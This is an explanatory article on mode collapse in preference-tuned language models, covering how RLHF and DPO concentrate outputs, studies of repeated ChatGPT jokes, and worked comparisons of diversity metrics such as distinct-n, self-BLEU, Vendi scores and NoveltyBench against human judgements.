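# Perceived and actual diversity in the outputs of preference-tuned language models

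## What a rater sees and what a model can produce

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models further trained on people's judgements about which answers are better. Researchers call this preference tuning, and its benefits can be large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that contract workers preferred a small tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3, an untuned model more than a hundred times its size.

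Tuned models also tend to repeat themselves. A person who asks one for a joke, a story or a business idea usually gets something that looks fresh, but someone who collects several hundred answers to the same request often finds the same few ideas recurring. This is usually called mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model that sometimes covered only a small part of the variety in its training data. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short online essay, the problem persists partly because tuning improves the typical answer, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs and not in casual use.

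### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. After "Why did the", for instance, a model might give "chicken" a probability of 30% and "scarecrow" 20%, and that draw would determine most of what follows. Users and developers can raise a setting called temperature to make the probabilities more even, or lower it to make them less even.

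For any prompt, a model assigns each possible answer a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A user who sends the prompt once sees one answer drawn according to these probabilities. The model's repertoire for that prompt is the set of distinct contents that appear over many separate requests, together with how often each appears.

Training sets a model's probabilities in stages. The longest stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the tuned model, gave Bush's name and dates in two sentences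 and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on prompts with example answers. About 40 contractors helped produce the data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' family of tuned models, and SFT used about 13,000 prompts.

Preference tuning comes next. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the labellers would prefer. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it widens the gap in probability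 between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Lambert describes later pipelines, from 2026, that add further rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check and merge several specialist models into one. Another language model now often compares the outputs, so "rater" does not always mean a person.

### What a preference label records

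*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data in their usual form: a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the better one. Write x for the prompt, a for the preferred answer and b for the other. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes the result as a score for each response.

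The score depends only on the prompt and one answer, not on what the model told the previous user or would tell the next one. Reinforcement learning also treats each answer separately, since one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, as Lambert notes. The form that InstructGPT's labellers filled in had twelve fields, including overall quality, invented facts, violent content and harmful advice, but none for whether the labeller had read something similar before.

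InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a labeller with nine stories on the screen could well notice that seven had the same plot. But the ranking cannot record that observation. Training breaks nine ranked answers into 36 pairs, and each pair records only which of the two was better.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a prompt express the same idea. A rater who sees only one answer can't detect the repetition, because they have nothing to compare it with. If a hundred raters see one answer each, about eighty will see the same idea, but none of them can know this. A rater who sees two independent answers has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of seeing the idea twice, so even a careful rater would miss the repetition 36% of the time.

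Averaging the ratings does not reveal a loss of diversity. If the common idea earns 7 points and every other idea earns 6, a model that gives the common idea in 80% of its answers averages 6.8. If the model starts giving that idea in every answer, its average rises to 7, which counts as an improvement on this measure.

Most training objectives include a counterweight, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose strength is usually written β. Lambert shows step by step that the optimal model for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and labellers prefer one of them 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the ratio between their probabilities becomes e², about 7.4, and the tuned model gives the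 favoured answer 88% of the time. Even a slight general preference for familiar text could produce such a gap. Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the favoured answer. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with three candidate answers, two liked almost equally and one heavily disliked. Pure reward maximisation always returns the narrow favourite and drops the runner-up along with the disliked answer.

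Under the same formula, the penalty does not even out answers with equal rewards. Two such answers keep the ratio they had before preference tuning, so if supervised fine-tuning left them at 80 to 20, they stay at 80 to 20. Actual training can fail to reach the distribution the formula gives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes systems that settle on a few outcomes even where several earn the same reward.

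Concentration is a problem only when a prompt has many acceptable answers. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants the same answer every time. A preference label has the same form for both kinds of prompt.

### A thousand requests for a joke

In an early count of a model's repertoire, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times between 22 and 31 January 2023, shortly after its release. They used ten differently worded requests and opened a new conversation for each request so that no answer could influence the next. Some requests produced more than one joke, for a total of 1,008.

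The researchers then grouped the jokes in steps. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and removing opening phrases such as "How about this one" and small differences in formatting left 128. Many of those were the same pun in slightly different words, such as the bicycle that fell over, or could not stand up by itself, because it was "two-tired". After the researchers merged these, 25 jokes accounted for about nine tenths of those ChatGPT had told. (The paper gives the total as 917 in one place and 909 in another, and the counts in its appendix add up to 920, but the share is 90 or 91% in every case.) The most frequent joke, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". That joke and three others, about a blushing tomato, a sad maths book and untrustworthy atoms, made up half of the collection.

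All 25 were old jokes that an internet search finds word for word. About half of the jokes outside the list were variations on those 25. In one, a man puts his money in the blender because he "wanted to make time fly", which combines two puns and makes no sense.

The published counts imply that two jokes drawn at random from the collection were the same only about 8% of the time, so a user who asked twice would nearly always have heard two different jokes. A repeat would have become more likely than not only at the fifth request. Twenty-five jokes is a small repertoire for a system with millions of users, but it is enough for a short conversation.

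The study provides limited evidence about tuning. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that the model had memorised the jokes in training, perhaps during RLHF, but they had no access to the model or its training data and no base model to compare it with. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an influential earlier online post, had mistakenly attributed the repetitiveness of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF in its original title. Its author later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, RLHF had not been used to train that model. The joke counts show how small a model's repertoire can be even when each answer looks acceptable on its own, but they describe only one version of one product in one month of 2023.

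### Three judgements, and the levels at which answers differ

Rated novelty is how new a single output seems to someone who does not see the others. A person who has never heard the scarecrow joke, for example, may find it new and clever. Perceived diversity is how varied a set of outputs seems to whoever looks at it, human or machine, such as a person who reads five of ChatGPT's jokes in a row. Actual diversity is how varied the model's whole repertoire is, and measuring it takes many separate requests and some way of counting.

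A figure for diversity means little unless its author states the level at which outputs were compared. The collection of 1,008 jokes contains 348 different texts if the jokes are compared by exact wording, but a few dozen different jokes if they are compared by pun. It has almost no variety in structure, since all but one of the jokes followed the same question-and-answer pattern. Stories can also be compared by plot, because two stories can share a sequence of events while differing in every name, setting and sentence. Differences in wording, names, length or format are surface variety, and differences in ideas, plots or arguments are content diversity.

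Outputs can also vary within one answer, across requests, or across models. A list of ten business ideas has variety within one answer if the ideas differ from each other. If ten users ask for ideas and all receive the same varied list, variety is high within each answer but low across requests. Variety across models determines whether a user who switches from one company's chatbot to another's gets anything new. A rater who judges one answer at a time can see only the variety within that answer, so an ordinary preference label can directly reward only that kind.

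### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that tuned models look more varied than they are can mean at least three things. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. People who judge single outputs cannot see repetition.

For a rater with no memory of earlier outputs, this is almost a matter of arithmetic. But real raters do remember, and anyone who had used ChatGPT for a week in 2023 might have been tired of its scarecrow joke. Testing the claim therefore requires cases in which people rated outputs one at a time and researchers also measured how varied the pool of outputs was. High ratings despite a narrow pool would support the claim, but if ratings fell as the pool narrowed, it would mean raters notice the repetition.

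2. Tuning leaves or adds variety of wording while variety of content shrinks.

Supporting this claim requires comparing a model before and after tuning on the same prompts, with separate measures for wording and content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers have released the intermediate versions from each stage. For creative writing prompts, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning version, while an index of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

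Measuring the effect of preference tuning requires isolating that stage, because comparing only the base and final models would not show which stage reduced diversity. Averaged over all 15 tasks in the study, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in the reasoning version, and DPO removed only a further 4%. In another version trained on broader data, the losses were 38% and 23%.

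3. Training rewards the appearance of variety, so models learn to display it.

This is the strongest of the three claims, and the pattern in Olmo 3 does not establish it. Wording could grow richer because raters like polished prose, even if nobody rewards variety. To support the claim, a study would first have to show that a reward model or a human rater scores outputs higher when they look more varied, even though their content is equally varied. It would then have to train one model on those scores and another without the reward for apparent variety, and find that the first gained surface variety without a matching gain in the variety of its content.

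## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

A study that tests whether wording grows richer while ideas narrow must measure the two separately, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure either. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 metrics that use only embeddings. Other metrics count words, grammatical patterns or ideas. The choice of metric can therefore change which of two models ranks as more varied.

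### Two invented sets of answers

Suppose two chatbots each answer the request "Suggest a way to raise money for the village library" six times, in separate conversations.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Hold a bake sale outside the church. | You could raise money with a raffle. |
| Neighbours might sell homemade cakes every Saturday. | You could raise money with a concert. |
| Why not set up a cake stall? | You could raise money with a quiz. |
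| Ask volunteers for buns and sell them. | You could raise money with a cookbook. |
| Run a quiz night at the pub. | You could raise money with a calendar. |
| Local bands could play a charity concert. | You could raise money with a marathon. |

The wording in Set A varies, but four of the six answers suggest selling home baking, one suggests a quiz and one suggests a concert. Set B uses the same sentence six times, with a different idea each time. Each set has 15 pairs of answers, and the ideas differ in 9 of the pairs in Set A and in all 15 in Set B. A library committee would find Set B more useful, so a metric of content diversity should score it higher.

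### Counting words and phrases

The simplest metric, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Each set contains 42 words. Set A uses 37 different words, so its distinct-1 score is 37/42, or 0.88. Set B uses only 12, which gives 0.29. The distinct-2 scores are 1.00 and 0.31. Set A does have more varied wording, but Set B has more varied ideas, which distinct-n does not measure.

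Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists who used the same ratio to assess children's speech had already met this problem: the more a child said, the lower the score. The corrected version is

EAD = N / ( V [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] ),

where N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different words to expect from C random draws if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. With V at 30,522, the value the researchers used, 10,000 draws give about 8,500 different words and 100,000 draws about 29,400. Plain distinct-1 therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.29 even though both samples come from the same source, while the corrected score stays at about 1.

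In a comparison of ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with crowdworkers' diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The correction is an approximation, since real words are far from equally common, and on Twitter posts the corrected score still fell with length. It does not affect the comparison between the two invented sets, because they are equally long and the formula divides both counts by the same number.

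Self-BLEU compares whole answers. BLEU is a score from machine translation that combines the shares of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in a set of reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula for a set S as

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, S without s),

so each output in turn takes the role of the translation and the others serve as references. A lower score means more variety. In Set B, each answer shares 6 of its 7 words with the others, 5 of its 6 two-word runs, 4 of 5 three-word runs and 3 of 4 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.81. No two-word run recurs in Set A, so its score is 0, and self-BLEU also puts the sets in the wrong order.

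The same error occurs with real outputs. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The sentences in one set were close paraphrases, while the other set included a couple who went out without their dog. The paraphrases scored 0.59 and the more varied set 0.49 on self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more varied.

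File compression is a faster way to find repeated text. The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined together divided by their size after compression by a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so Set B compresses well. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tested such scores on news summaries and found that the compression ratio closely tracked most of the slower word-overlap measures. A high ratio, defined this way, means more repetition. *SPA* (2026) treats low values as more repetition, so figures from different papers can run in opposite directions.

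Compression ratios depend heavily on length too. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37. The full articles had a higher ratio because longer texts give gzip more to match, not because the writing became more repetitive. One remedy is to cut every text to the same length. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100, which loses any variety that comes later. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each story's diversity score against those of other stories with the same word count, using a reference collection of 800,000.

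Texts can also repeat grammatical patterns. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, label every word with its part of speech and look for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across a collection, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have almost no words in common, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The researchers report the share of texts that contain a template, the number of templates per word, and the compression ratio of the part-of-speech labels.

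All six answers in Set B follow one template. In Set A, "the bake sale outside the church" and "the quiz night at the pub" also have the same sequence of labels, though their words and ideas differ. Templates can therefore explain why texts feel formulaic even when word counts indicate variety, but they don't show whether the ideas differ.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The most common embedding metric is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of n outputs:

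mean similarity = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs i < j.

A perfect embedding model would give a similarity of 1 to any two answers with the same idea and 0 to any two with different ideas. Set A would average 6/15, or 0.40, and Set B would average 0, correctly ranking Set B as more varied. Real embedding models also respond to wording. One might give 0.8 to two baking answers, 0.4 to two answers in Set A with different ideas, and 0.6 to any two answers in Set B because they share six of their seven words. Set A would then average 0.56 and Set B 0.60, so Set B would look less varied.

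Average dissimilarity also becomes insensitive to new ideas when there are already many. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows this with toy data. If m ideas are equally common and completely dissimilar, two random draws have an expected dissimilarity of 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of ideas from two to four raises this from 0.50 to 0.75, but doubling it from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

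Su and colleagues tested how well embedding metrics respond to three kinds of change: the number of categories in a collection, how evenly texts fall into them, and how far apart the categories are. They built series of collections in which only one of these changed and checked whether each metric ranked the collections correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half what it had been on simulated data, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy did best overall, and the Vendi score was their second recommendation.

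The result depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance responded poorly to the number and balance of categories with one model, reasonably well to both with a second, and well only to balance with a third. The test also used collections of 10,000 single sentences, whereas studies of chatbots often compare ten or fifteen long answers. A single figure is hard to interpret without a null baseline, and the later dispute over the Artificial Hivemind depends on that baseline.

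The Vendi score keeps more of the pattern of similarities than an average does. It starts from an n × n table K of the similarities between every pair of outputs, with ones on the diagonal. Let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ).

The score is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. Friedman and Dieng interpret it as the effective number of different items. With the perfect embedding model, Set A's nonzero eigenvalues are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the shares of its three ideas, so its score is 2.4. Set B scores 6.

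With the imperfect similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 3.1 for Set A and 3.2 for Set B. The order is right, unlike with mean similarity, but the gap is now only 0.1. If the shared sentence raised the similarities in Set B to 0.65, its score would drop to 2.9 and the order would be wrong again. A better formula cannot correct for an embedding model that rates outputs as similar because they share wording rather than ideas.

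### Counting different answers

Another approach is to group equivalent answers and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

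The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to label new pairs. To group a set of answers, a program takes them one by one and uses the model to compare each with a random member of every existing group. If the model finds a match, the answer joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. The score, distinctₖ, is the number of groups among k answers. If the model labels every pair correctly, Set A scores 3 and Set B scores 6.

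The small model sometimes judges pairs wrongly. *NoveltyBench* reports its accuracy on the 100 pairs held back for testing as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found 88% accuracy on 100 pairs from another dataset. Errors add up because one answer may go through several comparisons. If the model wrongly merged one in five pairs of different answers, independently each time, it would find an average of about four groups in Set B and would find all six only 3.5% of the time.

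Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and most produced few distinct answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Smaller models often gave more. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 5.2, while the 405-billion-parameter version averaged 3.2. These figures are now a historical baseline, but later studies have kept the method.

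Counting groups and averaging similarities can lead to different conclusions about the same outputs. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had reasoning models think in various languages before answering in English. When a distilled DeepSeek model thought in Bulgarian instead of English, the number of groups rose from 38% to 47% of the number of answers, indicating more variety. Mean similarity, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 81.2 to 81.3, indicating very slightly less variety.

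### Labelling ideas and taking the effective number

A count of groups leaves out how often each one occurs. Three ideas split 4, 1 and 1 get the same count as three ideas split 2, 2 and 2. If people or an LLM judge label the idea in each answer, the effective number takes the split into account:

effective number = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. Set A's shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 give 2.4, and an even split would give 3. This is the Vendi score with labels in place of embeddings, since two answers then have a similarity of either 1 or 0.

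Ecologists describe the variety of species in a habitat with a family of such numbers, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score into a similar family. For Set A, the plain count is 3, the entropy version is 2.4, and the version based on the chance that two random draws match is 2. The most extreme version, which depends only on the most common idea, is 1.5. ChatGPT's joke collection had an 8% chance of a match, so its effective number was about 12 by the version based on matching draws.

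The result depends on how finely the labels divide the ideas. If a labeller treats the quiz and the concert as one idea, "an evening event", and the cookbook and the calendar as another, "something to sell", the effective number falls from 2.4 to 1.9 for Set A and from 6 to 3.8 for Set B. Set B still scores higher, but the figures are only comparable with others that use the same labelling scheme. The measure also doesn't account for how different the ideas are, so a raffle and a marathon count as no further apart than a cookbook and a calendar.

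### What the choice of samples decides

Every metric describes the outputs collected, which may not represent the full range of what the model can produce. Suppose a model's true probabilities for three ideas are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Three requests will produce an average of 1.8 different ideas and ten requests will produce 2.7, so the number of different ideas per request falls from 0.60 to 0.27. Scores from 10 and 50 samples are therefore not comparable, even if both studies divide by the number of samples. Small samples also tend to miss rare ideas. An idea that appears in 1% of answers has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten requests and a 63% chance in a hundred.

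Measured diversity also depends on the sampling temperature. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which they regard as close to the best case for diversity because most providers set a lower default or cut off improbable words. Xu and Zhang used 0.6. If an answer depends on one choice between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes those probabilities to 91% and 9%.

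Raising the temperature varies some features of the outputs more than others. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B summarise film reviews at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95, about 97% of the summaries contained a common template, the same share as when the model always chose the most probable word. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites earlier work in which higher temperatures added more incoherence than novelty.

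Asking a model for one idea ten times gives different results from asking once for ten ideas. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, calls variety across separate answers "inter-response diversity" and variety within one answer "intra-response pluralism". In *NoveltyBench*, rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original increased variety only a little. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. Liu, Xu and colleagues likewise got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in one prompt.

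A study should therefore say which method it used, since only separate requests show how much answers vary from user to user.

### Answers for people and answers for software

Most diversity studies collect ordinary prose, but programs that use language models often request answers in JSON, a notation with labelled fields that software can read. Parikh (July 2026) tested whether this changes the answers in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*. Each model received 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each. The models were asked to reply with one word in one condition and with JSON containing one word in the other.

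For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the other 43 models' answers. An answer that half of the pool gives carries 1 bit of surprisal, and one that a quarter gives carries 2 bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories.

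XML, another notation for structured data, had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the full set of prompts, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suggests that models may have learned to give less varied answers in JSON and XML mainly during training for tool use, where both formats are common, though he could not test this directly. Asking for JSON accounted for nearly all the change. Among the 36 models whose providers could force the output into a fixed JSON structure, asking lowered average surprisal from 1.79 to 1.56 bits, and enforcing the structure lowered it only to 1.53.

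This surprisal score mainly measures variety across models. Variety within each model's own four answers, measured as the number of different answers divided by the number of samples, fell much less, from 0.42 to 0.39. Some models changed a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2's average surprisal halved, and Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain text but named it in all 20 of its JSON replies. Only six models individually showed a statistically significant change, all towards the common answers.

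Diversity scores from chat therefore overstate the variety that software receives in JSON. For example, a company that uses several models to simulate survey respondents may get more uniform answers than the same models would give in chat. The census tested only one-word answers and one wording for each format, so it doesn't show how much a story or a business plan would change inside a JSON field.

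### Why quality needs a separate score

Random words would score very well on distinct-n. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested this weakness by damaging sentences. When they shuffled all the words in GPT-4-turbo's sentences, distinct-4 rose from 93% to nearly 100%, and reversed self-BLEU rose from 80 to 97. Shuffling barely changed the embedding metrics, but grammatical but meaningless sentences raised one based on average cosine similarity from 27 to 42.

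The researchers also had GPT-4o judge which of two sets was more varied, and found that it agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time. They then checked how often each metric picked the same set as GPT-4o. On damaged or nonsensical sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in less than a third of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Embedding metrics agreed with GPT-4o in about 81%.

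This problem arises in practice with base models, whose answers can wander away from the request. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, took ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B and grouped them with NoveltyBench's method. The base model averaged 8.1 groups and a reward-model score of 1.3 for quality, against 2.6 groups and a score of 7.6 for the tuned version. Tuning reduced variety but raised quality, so either measure alone would give a one-sided picture of its effect. Neither shows how many of the base model's eight groups were usable answers. Effective semantic diversity, a metric discussed later with the comparisons of models before and after tuning, counts variety only among answers that pass a quality check.

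Several other metrics combine the two. NoveltyBench's utility score gives each new idea its quality rating and each repeat zero, then gives less weight to later answers:

utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × [answer i is new] × uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, the bracket is 1 for a new idea and 0 for a repeat, and p is the chance that a user asks for another answer, which the researchers set at 0.8. If every answer in the invented sets had a quality of 10, Set B would score 10. Set A would score 4.7 in the order shown, but 6.6 if its three different ideas came first.

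Liu, Xu and colleagues remove this dependence on order with a metric called diversity coverage. It divides the total quality of the distinct answers by the highest total possible for that number of answers, so Set A would score 50% in any order. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality ratings into the Vendi score.

Combined scores are more useful for choosing a model than for explaining its behaviour. In *NoveltyBench*, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.7 distinct answers in ten and a utility of 2.8. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 2.5 distinct answers but had almost the same utility, 2.9. The smaller model gave many weak answers, while the larger one repeated a few good ones. The quality ratings came from a reward model, so if reward models rate familiar text more highly, the combined score will too.

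### What each metric can detect

The table gives the scores for the two invented sets. The two embedding metrics use the imperfect similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. A study of whether tuning changes wording and ideas in opposite directions needs at least one metric from the first four rows, one from the last two, and a separate measure of quality.

| Metric | Set A | Set B | Can detect | Cannot detect |
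|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher = more varied) | 0.88 | 0.29 | Repeated words | One idea in different words |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0 | 0.81 | Repeated phrases | One idea in different words |
| Compression ratio (lower = more varied) | Lower | Higher | Repeated strings of any length | One idea in different words |
| Part-of-speech templates | Two answers match | All six match | Repeated sentence patterns | Differences in ideas |
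| Mean embedding similarity (lower = more varied) | 0.56 | 0.60 | General closeness in meaning, mixed with wording | The number of ideas and their balance |
| Vendi score (higher = more varied) | 3.1 | 3.2 | Number and balance of groups that the embeddings separate | Differences that the embeddings miss |
| Equivalence classes (higher = more varied) | 3 | 6 | Number of usefully different answers | How unevenly they occur |
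| Effective number of labelled ideas (higher = more varied) | 2.4 | 6 | Number and balance of ideas | Differences finer than the labels, and distance between ideas |

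## Asking people how varied or new outputs look

When metrics disagree about which of two sets is more varied, researchers can ask people, but people's ratings need checking too. Tevet and Berant knew of no earlier work that had thoroughly tested whether people can judge diversity. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), they produced sets of short texts whose variety they controlled, then checked how well human ratings and metrics reflected that variety.

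### Telling different ideas from different wording

The texts came from three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word opening. Ten crowdworkers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

In the first test, language models from 2019 wrote sets of ten answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. A good judge of diversity should have given higher scores to sets written at higher temperatures. One story was about a man who smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings printed in the paper were "It was a fire," while one ending at 1.1 was "It turned out to be a mechanic."

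In the second test, crowdworkers wrote the sets. Each worker first gave five answers that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one worker's varied answers ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" A rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", which make the same point. A good judge should score the varied set higher.

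The table gives the results for story endings, replies and completions, in that order. For the second test, it shows the percentage of sets that the best possible cut-off score would sort correctly. Guessing would sort 50% correctly.

| Judge | Correlation with temperature | Sets sorted correctly by content |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of ten) | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 95%, 81%, 89% |
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 77%, 67%, 68% |
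| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 90%, 79%, 81% |

Distinct-n scores correlated more strongly with temperature than people's ratings did, but distinct-n was much worse than people at detecting different ideas. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes wording. Garbled answers at high temperatures may also have weakened the correlation between people's ratings and temperature by lowering those ratings.

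People were best at the content test, so they did not mistake varied wording for varied content when they saw the answers side by side. But the test was easy, because each answer was a single sentence and the workers had made the sets as different or as similar as they could. The scores were also averages of ten people's ratings, and one reader would be less reliable. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people had difficulty rating sets of more than ten answers.

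People were less good at rating wording separately from ideas. When the researchers asked only about differences in form, the ratings still correlated at 0.35 to 0.56 with whether the ideas differed, even though workers had tried to vary the wording in both kinds of set. Part of this reflects real differences in wording, because distinct-n also correlated with whether the ideas differed, at 0.33 to 0.57. For replies, however, the correlation was 0.56 for people's ratings and only 0.34 for distinct-n, so a rater who notices different ideas may credit a set with more varied wording than it has.

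The way researchers ask also matters. When workers rated the similarity of each pair of replies instead of the whole set, the correlation with temperature fell from 0.81 to 0.74, and the ratings cost three times as much. Researchers can also have readers compare stories in triplets, a method discussed later with story plots.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, has compared computed and perceived diversity in much the same way. In *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) tested a standard measure, the average similarity of all pairs of items in a list, in studies of film and recipe recommendations with more than 500 participants. Some versions of the measure matched people's perceptions well, but the match depended on how the researchers computed similarity. They therefore advised checking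 each version against people's judgements in the setting where it will be used. The same advice applies to average embedding similarity, which has the same formula.

### Whether poor writing makes a set look less varied

In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, graduate students in language processing gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main tests, the researchers therefore had workers rate the quality of one answer first and then told them to ignore quality when they rated diversity. The researchers published no figures from the pilot, so the size of the effect is unknown.

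The results of an October 2026 study of short stories may reflect the same effect. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) introduced DivLM, a method for making a tuned model's stories more varied. They first trained a base model on novels and stories, then restored part of its ability to follow instructions, and then applied reinforcement learning to groups of ten stories per prompt. An LLM judge labelled each story's genre, tone and narrative style and picked out its named entities, such as characters. The reward was higher when the ten stories were spread evenly over the categories and shared few names. A story could earn this reward only if it passed at least two of three quality checks: it followed the prompt, had a proper ending and contained no remarks outside the story.

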